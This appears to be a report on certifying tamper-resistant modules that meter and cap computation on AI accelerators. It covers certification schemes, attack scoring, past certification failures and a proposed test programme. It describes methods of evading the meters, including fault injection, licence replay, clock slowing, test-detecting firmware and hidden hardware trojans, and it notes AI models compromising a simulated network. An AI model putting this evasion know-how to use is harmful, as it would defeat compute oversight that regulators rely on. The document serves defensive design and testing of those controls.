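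A manufacturer's wait for NIST begins only after a laboratory has finished testing. The ENFORCER R2 waited about 14 months, having joined the queue by 7 September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for the device. A security engine for Amazon's network cards took just over a year, according to sec-certs. Software can be quicker, and sec-certs' records put one DigiCert module at about 81 days. However, SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026, according to Archer (2026) in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*. It was still in the comment stage six months later.

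The backlog is shrinking. Lawlor (2025), of the laboratory Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and about 15 staff to handle them. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) had 181 on 26 November. Of the 173 it named, only 13 were waiting for a reviewer, most of them for less than a month. The active list includes 39 certificates from the first 26 days of November 2026, compared with 11 from all of November 2025. Most of the remaining delay comes from the review itself and the exchange of comments. NIST's *Modules In Process* shows that this exchange can send a laboratory back for more testing. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe a NIST project to automate parts of the process.

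Even the quickest of these reviews would take most of the three months that flexHEG's designers suggest between firmware versions. NIST (2025) states with its certificates that a product complies only while it uses the validated version. IBM's security policy for the 4770 covers fixed configurations and allows no firmware updates. NIST also warns that nobody has performed a reliability test and that the agencies give no warranty, so a FIPS certificate couldn't replace the failure-rate evidence that functional safety requires.

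### Common Criteria and the attack-potential score

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) begins with a *protection profile*, which states the threats and requirements for a class of product. A manufacturer then writes a *security target*, which applies the profile to one product and states which parts and functions the certificate will cover. The laboratory evaluates only what is in the security target, so a chip maker could leave unmetered integer arithmetic out of the target and still obtain a valid certificate.

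The *evaluation assurance level*, from EAL1 to EAL7, grades how closely the laboratory examines the product. At EAL1 the laboratory works mainly from the product and its manuals. At EAL4 it also studies the internal design and source code, and at EAL7 the developer must supply formal mathematical evidence about the design. A higher level means more evidence but does not necessarily mean a stronger product.

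Resistance to attack is graded separately, from 1 to 5, through *vulnerability analysis*. The laboratory looks for weaknesses, tries to exploit them, and scores the effort each attack takes. The European Union's certification scheme, EUCC, in use since February 2025, has two assurance levels based on these grades. "Substantial" covers grades 1 and 2, and "high" covers grades 3 to 5. EUCC certificates last up to five years.

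The attack-potential score adds points for five factors. Suppose a laboratory finds an attack on a licence-checking chip that takes one expert a month, using documents the manufacturer shares only with partners and equipment that a specialist laboratory would own. The general tables in the Common Criteria evaluation manual give this result:

| Factor | Outsider who can rarely reach the chip | Owner of the chip |
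|---|---|---|
| Time: up to one month | 4 | 4 |
| Skill: one expert | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge: restricted documents | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunity: difficult, or unlimited | 10 | 0 |
| Equipment: specialised | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 27 | 17 |

To pass grade 5, a product must have no workable attack that scores below 25. The threshold is 20 for grade 4, 14 for grade 3, and 10 for the two lowest grades. The chip passes grade 5 against the outsider but only grade 3 against its owner, even though the flaw is the same. A regulator therefore can't reuse a certificate that assumed a guarded server room, however high its grade.

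Evaluators of smart cards use different tables, which score finding an attack separately from repeating it on another card, and add the two scores. Grade 5 requires a total of 31. Separate scores are useful for AI chips because an owner with 10,000 of them needs to find an attack only once. But a chip could still pass grade 5 with an attack that scores 25 for discovery and 6 for repetition, which the owner could apply to chip after chip with little effort. For some physical attacks on payment terminals, the payment card industry's rules have required both a total of 26 points, on the industry's own scale, and at least 13 points for carrying out the attack on a terminal. A standard for safety modules needs a similar rule, probably with a higher minimum for repetition.

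### A protection profile for a safety module

Profiles for data-centre equipment commonly assume a locked room and trustworthy administrators. A profile for safety modules would have to drop both assumptions, because the owner employs the administrators and controls access to the room.

Smart cards already work this way. A pay-television card has to protect its secrets from the subscriber who holds it, and a payment terminal sits in a shop whose staff might tamper with it. Franking machines are an even closer match. They store prepaid postage that counts down with each letter, much as a licence counts down operations, and the office that owns the machine would gain by stopping the count. NIST lists security devices for them from Quadient, Pitney Bowes and FP InovoLabs.

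The tachograph, which records a lorry driver's hours, may be the best precedent because a whole industry has a motive to falsify its records. European law requires Common Criteria certification at grade 5 and an inspection by an approved workshop at least every two years. Police still find manipulated tachographs, but operators who cheat have to get past both the device and the inspections.

These products only have to make fraud unprofitable, and a bank can block a suspicious card and absorb the loss. A state that wants to train a forbidden model may spend far more than the computation is worth, and nobody can cancel the model afterwards. Ansari separates commercial, non-state and nation-state adversaries for this reason. Even the top Common Criteria grade doesn't settle whether a device would survive a nation-state attack. An attack by several experts working for more than six months, with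 several pieces of custom-built equipment, scores 36 even with unlimited access and public documents. A state could easily afford that attack, although its score is far above the pass mark for grade 5.

A profile would begin by listing the assets to protect. The regulator's assets are the operation count, the remaining allowance, the record of used licences, the firmware and the keys. The owner's are the models and data that pass through the accelerator, and the right to keep working under a valid licence. The profile must then connect each threat to an objective, and each objective to a function that a laboratory can evaluate.

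| Threat | Objective | Required function |
|---|---|---|
| The owner opens the enclosure or disturbs the power supply | Stop the accelerator before the attacker controls it | Tamper detection, key erasure and permanent disabling |
| The owner reuses a licence or reinstalls old firmware | Accept each licence once, and only current firmware | Replay detection and a protected record of versions |
| The owner finds work that the meter misses | Count all arithmetic | A meter with a stated error for every instruction |
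| The owner slows the module's clock | Keep the limit whatever the clock shows | A cap on operations that doesn't depend on time |
| An authority or designer uses the module to spy | Release only the data named in the published policy | A fixed output format that the owner can inspect |
| An outsider forges a licence or a command | Obey only the authorised parties | Signature checks with replaceable algorithms |

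The Common Criteria catalogue has requirements for many of these functions, including physical protection, replay detection and failing into a secure state. One requirement, "maximum quotas", limits how much of a resource a user may consume over a given period. But the catalogue has no requirement for the accuracy of a meter, so the profile would have to define one, which the framework allows.

The certificate's protection applies only when the profile's assumptions hold. This profile would have to assume that the authority guards its signing key and knows who owns which chips. A version for owners who fear discovery could use a tamper-evident enclosure and assume regular inspections. If owners don't fear discovery, the profile could not assume inspections and would need an enclosure that disables the chip on its own if someone tampers with it. Two separate profiles would be better, because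 a single one would tempt manufacturers to meet the easier conditions and advertise the same name.

### What the evaluators missed

In October 2017, researchers led from Masaryk University announced a flaw, known as ROCA, in how chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated keys for RSA, a widely used form of encryption. The flaw let an outsider work out a private key from its public counterpart, at an estimated cost of tens of thousands of dollars for a common 2,048-bit key. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec et al., 2017) reported that the affected code was in products certified under FIPS 140-2 and under Common Criteria at EAL5 with additions. The code had been in use since at least 2012, so the flaw went unnoticed for at least five years.

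The second case is a flaw in Infineon's code for another kind of signature, which Roche, of the French security company NinjaLab, described in *EUCLEAK* (2024). An attacker with the device in hand and specialised equipment could extract its private key. By Roche's count, the flaw went undetected for 14 years, longer than the first, and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest grade of vulnerability analysis.

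Eighty evaluations missed the same flaw, but they were not independent. If they had been, and each had a 10% chance of finding it, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been about one in 4,600. A laboratory that evaluates a passport or a bank card normally relies on the existing certificate for the chip and its code library, and concentrates on what the new manufacturer has added. This avoids much repeated work, but it also means that one mistake can pass into dozens of certificates. A single certified guarantee processor used in every brand of accelerator would carry the same risk.

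ROCA also exposed a limit of conformance testing. The chip chose its keys in a flawed way, but the keys still encrypted and signed correctly, so a functional test would have passed them. Similarly, a meter that misses one unusual instruction could pass its reference workloads.

The schemes were slow to deliver repairs. When Roche published, Infineon had a corrected library ready, but Roche knew of no completed Common Criteria evaluation of it. Customers required to buy certified products therefore had to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a corrected version without a certificate. EUCC, which the European Commission adopted some months before EUCLEAK became public, obliges certificate holders to analyse vulnerabilities found after certification, lets certifiers suspend or withdraw certificates, and includes a procedure for patches. These rules should speed up the response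 to a flaw, but they do little to help find one.

The public record of certification consists almost entirely of failures, because when a laboratory finds a flaw, the manufacturer usually fixes it before the product goes on sale and the public never hears of it. In figures that NIST released in the early 2000s, laboratories had found security flaws in 80 of 164 modules they tested. Many of those flaws would otherwise have reached customers. An attack like EUCLEAK, which requires physical access to the device and specialised equipment, may be what remains once evaluation has ruled out easier ones. These are good reasons to require evaluation, but a regulator shouldn't treat a certificate as proof that a state-backed owner will find no flaws.

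Outsiders revealed both flaws, although Infineon's code was secret. Yet the attack-potential score gives a design up to 11 points if an attacker needs closely guarded information. An open-source guarantee processor, which rival states would insist on, would get none of these points. The example attack would score 14 against an open design and 17 against one with restricted documents, so the open design would be rated weaker even if hundreds of researchers had examined it. A profile for safety modules should require designs to reach the pass mark without any points for secrecy.

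### Attackers who use AI

The tables measure the human effort an attack takes, which AI reduces. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, working unaided, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Simulated networks are very different from sealed hardware, but finding an attack on a chip also involves reading code, studying documents and planning experiments, which AI systems do well.

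The owner's attack scored 17, but the total would fall to 10 if an AI system cut the work from a month to a day and let a proficient engineer replace the expert. The time score would fall from 4 to 0 and the skill score from 6 to 3. A chip that had passed grade 3 would then pass only the lowest two grades. The AI system would add nothing to the score if anyone could rent it, because standard equipment gets no points under the scoring tables.

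AI help lowers the score most for attacks that depend mainly on thinking. An attack that takes an expert more than six months, with public documents, ordinary equipment and unlimited access, scores 25, just enough for the chip to meet grade 5. If a proficient engineer with AI help could do it within a month, the attack would score 7, and the chip would fail every grade without any change to its design.

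Physical work is harder to speed up. Someone still has to obtain the chip, open the enclosure without triggering it and operate the equipment, then do the same to the next chip. The minimum for repeating an attack should therefore be based on the physical work each device requires, because points for scarce expertise may not last. Laboratories should also state which AI tools they used and when they calculated the score. They could then repeat the calculation each year with current tools, since five years is far too long for a certificate to rely on a score that may fall this quickly.

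Evaluators have the same AI tools as attackers, and they can start earlier because the manufacturer gives them the source code and circuit designs. A laboratory that ran capable AI systems over a code library before certifying it might well have found ROCA or EUCLEAK. It is hard to guess whether attackers or evaluators gain more overall, but attackers have a lasting advantage because they can use newer AI systems on chips that have already left the factory.

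### Replaceable cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* names no algorithms and describes no immediate threat to the public. It says the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies will move to those standards in the first half of 2027, sooner than planned.

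A company can replace the software on its servers in months, but an accelerator may stay in use for many years with its original circuits. The security blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* have permanent built-in keys and check licences with ECDSA, an older signature method, as Ansari describes. Nobody outside the two companies and the governments they briefed can tell whether ECDSA is among the weakened methods.

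Estonia's experience with ROCA shows the value of supporting a second cryptographic method. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, and in November 2017 the government suspended their certificates. But the cards' chips could also use elliptic-curve cryptography, which ROCA did not affect, so most holders could switch to it through an online update. By contrast, nobody can update the firmware on YubiKeys, the small login devices on which Roche demonstrated EUCLEAK. Their manufacturer, Yubico, replaced Infineon's library in new devices, but the older ones will keep the flaw.

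A safety module should therefore have at least two signature methods based on different mathematics, and require a valid signature from each before it accepts a licence, so that an attacker would have to break both. If one failed, the authority could retire it and rely on the other while it prepared a replacement. Retiring a method has to be irreversible, or an owner could return the module to the broken one. The update mechanism needs the strongest protection, because anyone who can forge an update can remove every other check.

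A signature under ML-DSA, one of the new US post-quantum standards, takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common ECDSA signature. For a chip with 10,000 security blocks, each needing its own signed licence, a full set of signatures would grow from 640 kilobytes to about 24 megabytes. The circuits to check them would also be much larger, and probably too large to repeat thousands of times across a chip. They would fit more easily in a central guarantee processor, which is an advantage of flexHEG over distributed off-switches.

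Certification also has to allow for a change of algorithm. A module that switched to an algorithm outside its validated version would lose its FIPS certificate, and a new one might take months, with a known weakness in the meantime. Before the first chip is sold, the laboratory should evaluate both methods and the procedure for retiring one, so that the authority can make the switch within days.

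## What tests would a module have to pass?

Testing should start with the cheap tests and end with those that destroy devices or take months, so that an early failure avoids the cost of the rest. The table applies that order to the compute-limit clause. This clause requires a module to have a meter accurate to 1%, halt within 10 seconds and 2 × 10¹⁶ further operations, work without relying on an outside clock, and have an allowance of zero after a power cut. No published standard gives sample sizes for such a module, so the table's numbers are one workable choice for an accelerator that performs 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

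| Stage | Requirement tested | Pass criterion | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | Every arithmetic unit has a meter and a halt signal | Reviewers can trace both for every unit and find no undocumented mode | That the factory built this design |
| Functional tests | Meter error and halting delay | 30 devices stay within the limits on every workload and halt 3,000 times without a miss | Accuracy on programs that nobody tried |
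| Interruptions | The limit holds without power, clock, network or sensors | No extra allowance after 20,000 power cuts, and no excess arithmetic under any fault or pair of faults | Behaviour when three or more things fail together |
| Induced faults and leakage | A disturbed module refuses false licences and keeps its keys secret | No false licence accepted in a million attempts, and no leak above a stated size | Resistance to better equipment or more patience |
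| Physical tampering | Opening the enclosure disables the accelerator | None of 30 sacrificed samples ever runs again | Resistance to methods outside the ten that the laboratory tried |
| Open-ended attack | Breaking the limit costs more than a stated minimum | A team with $2 million and six months gains no unlicensed computation | What a richer team could do |
| Cluster tests | The shared operation count is never too low | 64 devices attach correct counts, even when some of them fail | Behaviour of 100,000 devices |

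### Design review and functional tests

NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream* sorts the evidence for a FIPS 140-3 certificate by whether the tester gets it from documents, from source code, or by running the module. The design review uses documents and code. Reviewers list every circuit that can add or multiply, and check that each has a line to the meter and a line from the halting circuit. They also list every debug port and factory mode, since any of these might let an owner compute without being metered.

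The laboratory should also use the review to design the later tests. Suppose the review finds that the meter uses a 64-bit counter, which returns to zero after about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 2.6 hours on this chip. The counter could never reach the 10²⁰ operations in a 14-hour licence, so the chip would never halt. A laboratory that tested only 50-second licences to save time would still pass the chip, so at least one test has to run a full-length licence to the end. For a licence of 10²² operations, which lasts 58 days, the laboratory might instead start the counter close to the limit, although an owner could misuse any feature that sets the counter.

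To test the meter, the laboratory needs workloads whose operation count it can calculate by hand. Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices takes about 2 × 10¹² operations, half of them multiplications and half additions, so 50,000 such products use up a licence for 10¹⁷ operations. Running 40 workloads at every combination of three voltages, three temperatures and three clock speeds takes 1,080 runs per device, or about a day.

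The clause's tolerances leave a range of job sizes for which the chip may either finish the job or stop it. A meter with a 1% error reaches 10¹⁷ when the true count is between 9.9 × 10¹⁶ and 1.01 × 10¹⁷, and the chip may then perform up to 2 × 10¹⁶ more operations. A job of 9.8 × 10¹⁶ operations must therefore finish, and a job of 1.3 × 10¹⁷ must not.

The laboratory also has to check that arithmetic has stopped, because a chip could stop sending results but keep computing. One way is to run a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result. When the chip halts, its power use should fall. The laboratory then loads a new licence and reads from memory how far the chain had got.

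If 30 devices each halt 100 times without a miss, that gives the 3,000 successes needed to show a failure rate below 0.1%. The evidence about manufacturing is weaker because only 30 devices were tested, which shows only that fewer than about 10% of the batch have a defect these tests would reveal.

A module also needs to be tested with malformed licences, since a damaged or deliberately altered file might crash the software that reads it. Ansari notes that systematic testing still finds design flaws and crashes in systems built on TrustZone, which isolates sensitive code on many Arm processors.

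### How many false alarms are too many?

If each device wrongly halts once every *T* years on average, a fleet of 100,000 has 100,000 ÷ (365 × *T*) wrongful halts a day. The last column assumes the halts are independent.

| Wrongful halts per device | Wrongful halts in the fleet | Chance of a day without any |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 years | 27 a day | Almost zero |
| One in 100 years | 2.7 a day | 6% |
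| One in 1,000 years | One every 3.7 days | 76% |
| One in 10,000 years | One every 37 days | 97% |

Large clusters already stop often for reasons other than wrongful halts. Meta's 16,000 accelerators had more than eight interruptions a day while training Llama 3, which would be about 54 a day for 100,000 accelerators at the same rate. One wrongful halt per device every 100 years would add 5% to these interruptions. One every ten years would add 50%, which few buyers would accept. A limit of one per device every 100 years therefore seems reasonable for halts that the owner can reverse by loading a new licence.

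A limit of one false alarm per 100 device-years is far too lax for a tamper response that destroys the chip. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would lose 1,000 a year, worth $30 million at $30,000 each. A limit of one per 10,000 device-years would reduce the loss to ten a year, but a laboratory would need about 30,000 device-years of testing without a false alarm to confirm it. The module could instead halt when one sensor reports tampering and destroy the chip only when a second sensor agrees. This would prevent most accidental destruction, but an attacker would have to defeat only one of the two sensors to keep the chip from being destroyed.

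These rates also leave out shared faults. If a date error halted every device at once, it would count as one wrongful halt per device, even though the whole data centre would shut down.

### Cutting off power, clock, network and sensors

To catch a module that raises its allowance before it records the licence as used, the laboratory has to cut the power between the two steps. If loading takes a tenth of a second and the gap lasts 10 microseconds, a cut at a random moment has a one in 10,000 chance of hitting the gap. It is better to make each cut 5 microseconds later than the last, which takes 20,000 cuts and will hit the gap if the module's timing is steady. If each restart takes a minute, the laboratory could finish in a day and a half by splitting the cuts among ten devices.

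Restarts can also weaken encryption. The cipher that Petrie and Aarne suggest for traffic between accelerators needs a new number for every message, and a single repeat could allow an attacker to work out the key. A module that kept its key but restarted its numbering after a power cut would reuse numbers. Their method of counting operations across a cluster also relies on a restart to erase the accelerator's memory. Memory chips hold data longer when cold, so the laboratory should chill a device, restart it quickly and check for leftover data.

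The laboratory slows the module's clock by half, then stops it, and checks each time that the accelerator stays within the cap on further operations. It disconnects the network for the full term of a licence. It also unplugs each tamper sensor, which should halt the chip, because cutting a sensor's wire is an obvious way to begin an attack. The laboratory can test every pair of interruptions, since ten kinds make only 45 pairs.

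According to atsec's *FIPS 140-3 vs 140-2* (2024), a level 3 module may either protect itself against temperatures and voltages outside its normal range or rely on tests of how it behaves under those conditions. A safety module should have to protect itself, as level 4 requires, because its owner controls the cooling and the power supply.

In the distributed off-switch design, for example, an owner who chilled the chip until its random numbers began to repeat could reuse an old licence. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* recommends evaluating physical sources of randomness under several operating conditions, and this becomes compulsory after 31 December 2026.

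### Induced faults and leaking secrets

In a fault-injection test, the laboratory submits a false licence and disturbs the chip as it checks the signature, using a voltage glitch, a magnetic pulse or a laser. The tester does not know the right moment or strength in advance, so a computer tries many combinations. For example, 1,000 timings, 20 durations and 20 voltages make 400,000 attempts, which take 11 hours at ten a second.

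A module that rejected a million false licences in a row could still accept up to three in a million. At that rate, an owner making ten attempts a second would succeed about every nine hours. If the module imposed a one-minute wait after each false licence, the same attack would take nearly eight months on average. The standard should require the wait as well as the test. The laboratory would need samples with the wait switched off, because a million attempts would otherwise take almost two years.

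Side-channel tests check whether a chip's power use, timing or radio emissions reveal its secrets. The module needs only a public key to check a licence, so that step has no secret key to leak. The private key that the module uses to sign its usage reports is a more valuable target, because an owner who extracted it could sign a false operation count.

ISO/IEC 17825 specifies side-channel tests for levels 3 and 4 of the standard behind FIPS 140-3. The laboratory records thousands of *traces*, each a measurement of the chip's power use or emissions during one cryptographic operation. In one common test, some traces come from a fixed input and the others from random inputs. If the averages of the two groups differ at any moment by more than chance would explain, the chip is leaking information about its data.

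Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, found that the 2016 edition could fail good chips and pass bad ones. It allowed a 5% risk of a false alarm at every point on the trace. Even though a second test had to find the same leak in the same place, a chip with no leak would fail more than half the time once the trace had 600 points. The number of traces needed to detect a real leak depends on *d*, the size of the leak relative to the noise. If the risks of a false alarm and of a missed leak are both 5%, the number for a single test is about:

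*N* = 52 ÷ *d*²

Whitnall and Oswald recovered keys from three ordinary chips using leaks as small as about 0.04, which take about 32,500 traces to detect reliably. The 2016 edition required 10,000 traces at level 3 and 100,000 at level 4. Detecting a leak of 0.001 takes 52 million traces, and other researchers have broken protected hardware using as many as 500 million. A pass is therefore informative only if the report gives the smallest leak the test could have found.

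ISO (2024) updated the methods in a second edition. It rates the assurance they can provide as low to medium, because the tester treats the device as a closed box, and warns that attackers with more resources may succeed against a device that passed. The tests also cover only cryptographic operations, so they would miss a key leaking as it moved between two parts of the chip. For a module that has to resist attacks by a state, the laboratory should use the design documents to decide where to measure. The United States has not yet settled its own pass marks. Schaffer (2021) published a draft of them in *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics*, and NIST was still developing them in January 2025.

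Evaluators often check the results while still collecting traces, and stop when the answer looks clear. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *The Price of Peeking*, measured the effect by attaching random labels to real recordings, so any leak the test detected was a false alarm. Repeated checks raised false alarms in 2.7% to 12.9% of trials, compared with 0.0% to 4.7% for a single check at the end. They also tried a statistical method that stays valid however often the evaluator looks. It needed roughly twice as many traces to find weak signals, but on strong ones it typically stopped after 2% to 8% of the planned number. All the recordings came from one device, so the exact figures may differ on other devices. A standard could either fix the number of traces in advance or require a statistical method that allows repeated checks.

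### Tampering and open-ended attack

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* suggests tools for physical tests, including utility knives, dental picks, a hammer, a heat gun and a rotary tool. Tests with these tools imitate an attacker with a home workshop. A safety module for use between states would also have to withstand X-rays, corrosive chemicals and a focused ion beam, which can cut and reconnect the wiring inside a chip.

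The programme in the table allows ten methods of attack with three samples each, and some samples run only on the enclosure's battery. After every attack, engineers try to start the accelerator, since some GPUs survived the explosive charges tested at BSides Las Vegas. Three samples per method could miss a weakness, because an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing all three times. But 30 samples per method would destroy 300 accelerators, worth $9 million. If the enclosure surrounds a whole rack costing about $3 million, even three samples per method would cost $90 million, so the laboratory would have to use dummy racks with heaters in place of most of the chips.

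A tamper-evident enclosure needs a different test. The laboratory opens and repairs 30 devices, mixes them with 30 untouched ones, and asks inspectors to sort them without telling them how many are in each group. The test measures the share of tampered devices the inspectors miss and the share of untouched devices they flag, which would lead them to accuse honest owners.

Attackers will not follow the plan used in these tests, so in the open-ended stage an independent team tries to get around the limit in any way it can. The team receives the full design, the source code, 20 devices and current AI tools. The standard should define success precisely, for example as making a device perform 2% more operations than its licence allows or sign a false usage report. It should also require a bonus for success, paid by someone other than the manufacturer, because a team that depends on the manufacturer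 for its next contract has a reason to search less thoroughly.

A test team with $2 million has 0.2% of the $1 billion that *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* assumes for a covert national project, so its failure to break a module is little direct evidence that such a project would also fail. The team's partial successes may be more useful. If the team extracted a key from one device but could not repeat the attack on a second, the regulator would learn roughly how far the module is from failing. The laboratory should report partial successes to the regulator along with the test result.

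### Testing a whole cluster

A module can work correctly alone and still fail to keep the count that devices share. To test the shared count, the laboratory connects 64 devices and runs jobs whose totals it knows. It then unplugs several devices in the middle of a job and delays some of the messages between devices. It also restarts one device, which gives that device a new identity and a count of zero, and tries to feed the device's earlier results back in as ordinary outside data.

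Long transfers are a harder case because a device attaches its operation count before it sends the data. It might keep computing during the transfer and use the new results to change the last part of the data. In a ten-second transfer, this chip could add 2 × 10¹⁶ uncounted operations. Petrie and Aarne propose that the sender include an allowance for these operations in the attached count and stop the transfer if the true count exceeds the attached one. The laboratory should exceed the allowance and check that the transfer stops.

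Petrie and Aarne would also let small amounts of unexplained data into the cluster, provided the devices record the total. An obvious way to cheat is to split a partly trained model into thousands of small files, so the laboratory should try that too.

Sixty-four devices are too few to reveal rare faults. If a fault strikes each device once in a million days on average, the laboratory would see it about every 43 years, but a fleet of 100,000 would see it every ten days. The laboratory can simulate some effects of fleet size, for example by loading one device with a list of a million imaginary accelerators. Other effects can be tested well only on a real fleet, so the certificate should stay provisional until a large customer has used the module for several months.

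### What formal verification can replace

A formal proof shows that a design meets a written statement for every possible input. For the meter, the statement could be that each instruction raises the count by exactly the number of additions and multiplications it performs. This proof would cover rare instructions that 40 workloads might miss, so it could replace much of the functional testing of the meter's logic. El-Hadedy completed a proof of this kind for WADJET's release logic, which is a much smaller circuit.

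The best-known large example is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that keeps other programs apart. In 2009 its developers proved that about 8,700 lines of C code met their specification. The project took about 20 person-years. Testing had found 16 defects, and the proof work found another 144. The proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, several hundred lines of assembly code and the hardware were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, but the proof still depends on the hardware being correct. On chips affected by Meltdown, a processor flaw made public in 2018, a program could read memory that a correct kernel had closed to it.

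DARPA, the US defence research agency, used seL4 in a programme called HACMS. In one test, professional attackers started with control of the camera software on an unmanned Boeing helicopter and could not reach the flight controls in six weeks. Dalrymple's conclusion from HACMS that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs goes a little too far, because the proofs covered only critical parts of the software and the attackers had limited time. But few other systems have done as well with an attacker already inside. Dalrymple considers protection against physical and electromagnetic attacks much less certain.

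OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for a root of trust, and Petrie and colleagues suggest extending one of them to make the guarantee processor. Neither seems to have a proof that covers the whole chip. The most relevant result is a 2024 proof by Tollec and colleagues that OpenTitan's defence against induced faults withstands any single flipped bit. In this defence, two copies of the processor run the same program and a circuit compares them. Tollec and colleagues also found a weakness in the processor's short-term storage, and OpenTitan adopted their fix. But a strong glitch can flip many bits at once, so the laboratory would still have to attack real chips. Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia, whose designs are closed, also appears to have formally verified security logic on small processors inside its GPUs.

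Dalrymple expects AI to make formal verification much cheaper. An AI-written proof can be trusted as much as a person's, because a small checking program accepts only valid steps. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an AI-written proof of a complete safety module or of its firmware.

A valid proof can be useless if the statement it proves is too weak. For example, "the meter never overcounts" is true of a meter that always reads zero. People therefore have to review the statement, and the laboratory can test it by planting 100 errors in copies of the design and checking that the proof fails for each one.

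### Devices that behave well only when tested

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test. The software detected the test from the steering angle, speed, running time and air pressure. On a test bench, where the wheels turn but nobody steers, it switched on the full emissions controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the high emissions a year earlier by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

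Within days of the accusation, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests under normal driving conditions and refused to describe them in advance. The European Union had been preparing road tests before the scandal and made them compulsory for new models from September 2017. Since September 2020, its member states have also had to check vehicles already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 new registrations a year.

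An accelerator built to cheat would have plenty of clues that it was in a laboratory. The workloads would match a published list, the chip would be only days old, and it would have a few dozen neighbours instead of thousands. It could count correctly for its first 1,000 hours and then start to miss operations. Several rules would make this harder:

- The laboratory writes some of the workloads itself, after the manufacturer has handed over the devices.
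- Test licences have the same format, signing key and typical size as ordinary ones.
- Some devices run for at least 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, before the meter tests.
- The manufacturer discloses every condition that changes how the module counts or halts, and loses the certificate if it leaves one out.
- Inspectors may test devices in service without notice.

Unannounced tests in service are the most important of these, because they check devices where someone would have a reason to cheat. If 1% of the devices in a fleet undercount, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If each test job took a minute, testing all 300 would take only five hours of accelerator time in total. The jobs would have to look like the owner's normal work; otherwise the chip could detect them.

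Surprise tests are harder to arrange for modules than they were for Volkswagen's cars, which anyone could drive on a public road, because an outsider needs the owner's help to run a test job in a private data centre. The standard would have to make giving testers access a condition of holding a licence. Even with that access, no number of surprise tests will reliably find a backdoor that activates only on receiving a secret signal.

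### When to test again

Under the older FIPS 140-2 rules, a product needed the equivalent of a new validation if more than 30% of its security-relevant features had changed, according to atsec's *Zen or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance*. A percentage is a poor trigger for a safety module, because changing one line of code could switch off the meter. It makes more sense to base retesting on which functions a change affects. The times below are rough estimates.

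| Change | Tests to repeat | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware that cannot affect the limit | Design review of the change, a short functional test and all proofs | 1–2 weeks |
| Firmware for the meter, halting, licences or updates | Everything except physical tampering, with a shorter open-ended attack | 2–3 months |
| New accelerator with the same module and enclosure | Design review, functional tests, interruptions, induced faults and cluster tests | 2–3 months |
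| New enclosure or cooling system | Physical tampering and open-ended attack | 6 months or more |
| New kind of workload | Meter tests on the new workload | Days |

A new number format should also trigger meter tests. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 doesn't support, so a meter designed for the H100 might not count them. A newly discovered attack should trigger new tests too, just as a change to the device should. NIST can revoke a product's certificate when a security flaw is found. Under its older rules, it also waived its fee for manufacturers that submitted fixes for publicly listed vulnerabilities, which gave them a reason to report problems promptly. The test rules also change. For example, NIST updated its FIPS 140-3 guidance four times between February and November 2026.

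The full programme uses 119 accelerators, since the 30 from the functional tests can be reused in the cluster. At $30,000 each, they cost about $3.6 million. The attack team adds $2 million and the laboratory perhaps $1.4 million, for a total of about $7 million. That is $7 a chip for a manufacturer that sells a million accelerators, but $700 for one that sells 10,000. The latter is more than 2% of the price, which exceeds the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne think buyers would normally tolerate for the whole module.

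Time is the bigger problem for a large manufacturer. Nvidia aims to release a new data-centre design every year, and the full programme would take around nine months even if some stages overlapped. The best remedy is to keep the same guarantee processor and enclosure for several generations of accelerator, so that most of the evidence carries over. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources* similarly allows sufficiently similar hardware modules to share a certificate. An interlock makes this easier because it treats the accelerator as a black box, but new chips exchange data faster and give off more heat, so both the interlock and the enclosure will eventually have to change.

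## How could anyone know that the delivered device matches the tested one?

A certificate covers a design and the few samples a laboratory tested. A factory in another country may make the devices a data centre receives a year later, and several companies handle each one on the way. Any of them could supply a device that looks like the certified one but doesn't enforce the limit.

The delivered device could differ from the tested one in its circuit. Most chip designers don't own a factory, so they send the layout as a computer file to a foundry, which uses it to make masks, the stencils for printing the pattern onto silicon. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person with access to the file could replace a few logic cells without help from anyone else at the foundry. Later updates cannot remove such a change from the chip.

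A firm that assembles the circuit boards could fit an inferior copy of a genuine part or load different firmware. The first code a chip runs is the hardest to check, because other checks depend on it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that secure boot relies on firmware to report on its own integrity, so malicious start-up code could report that nothing is wrong.

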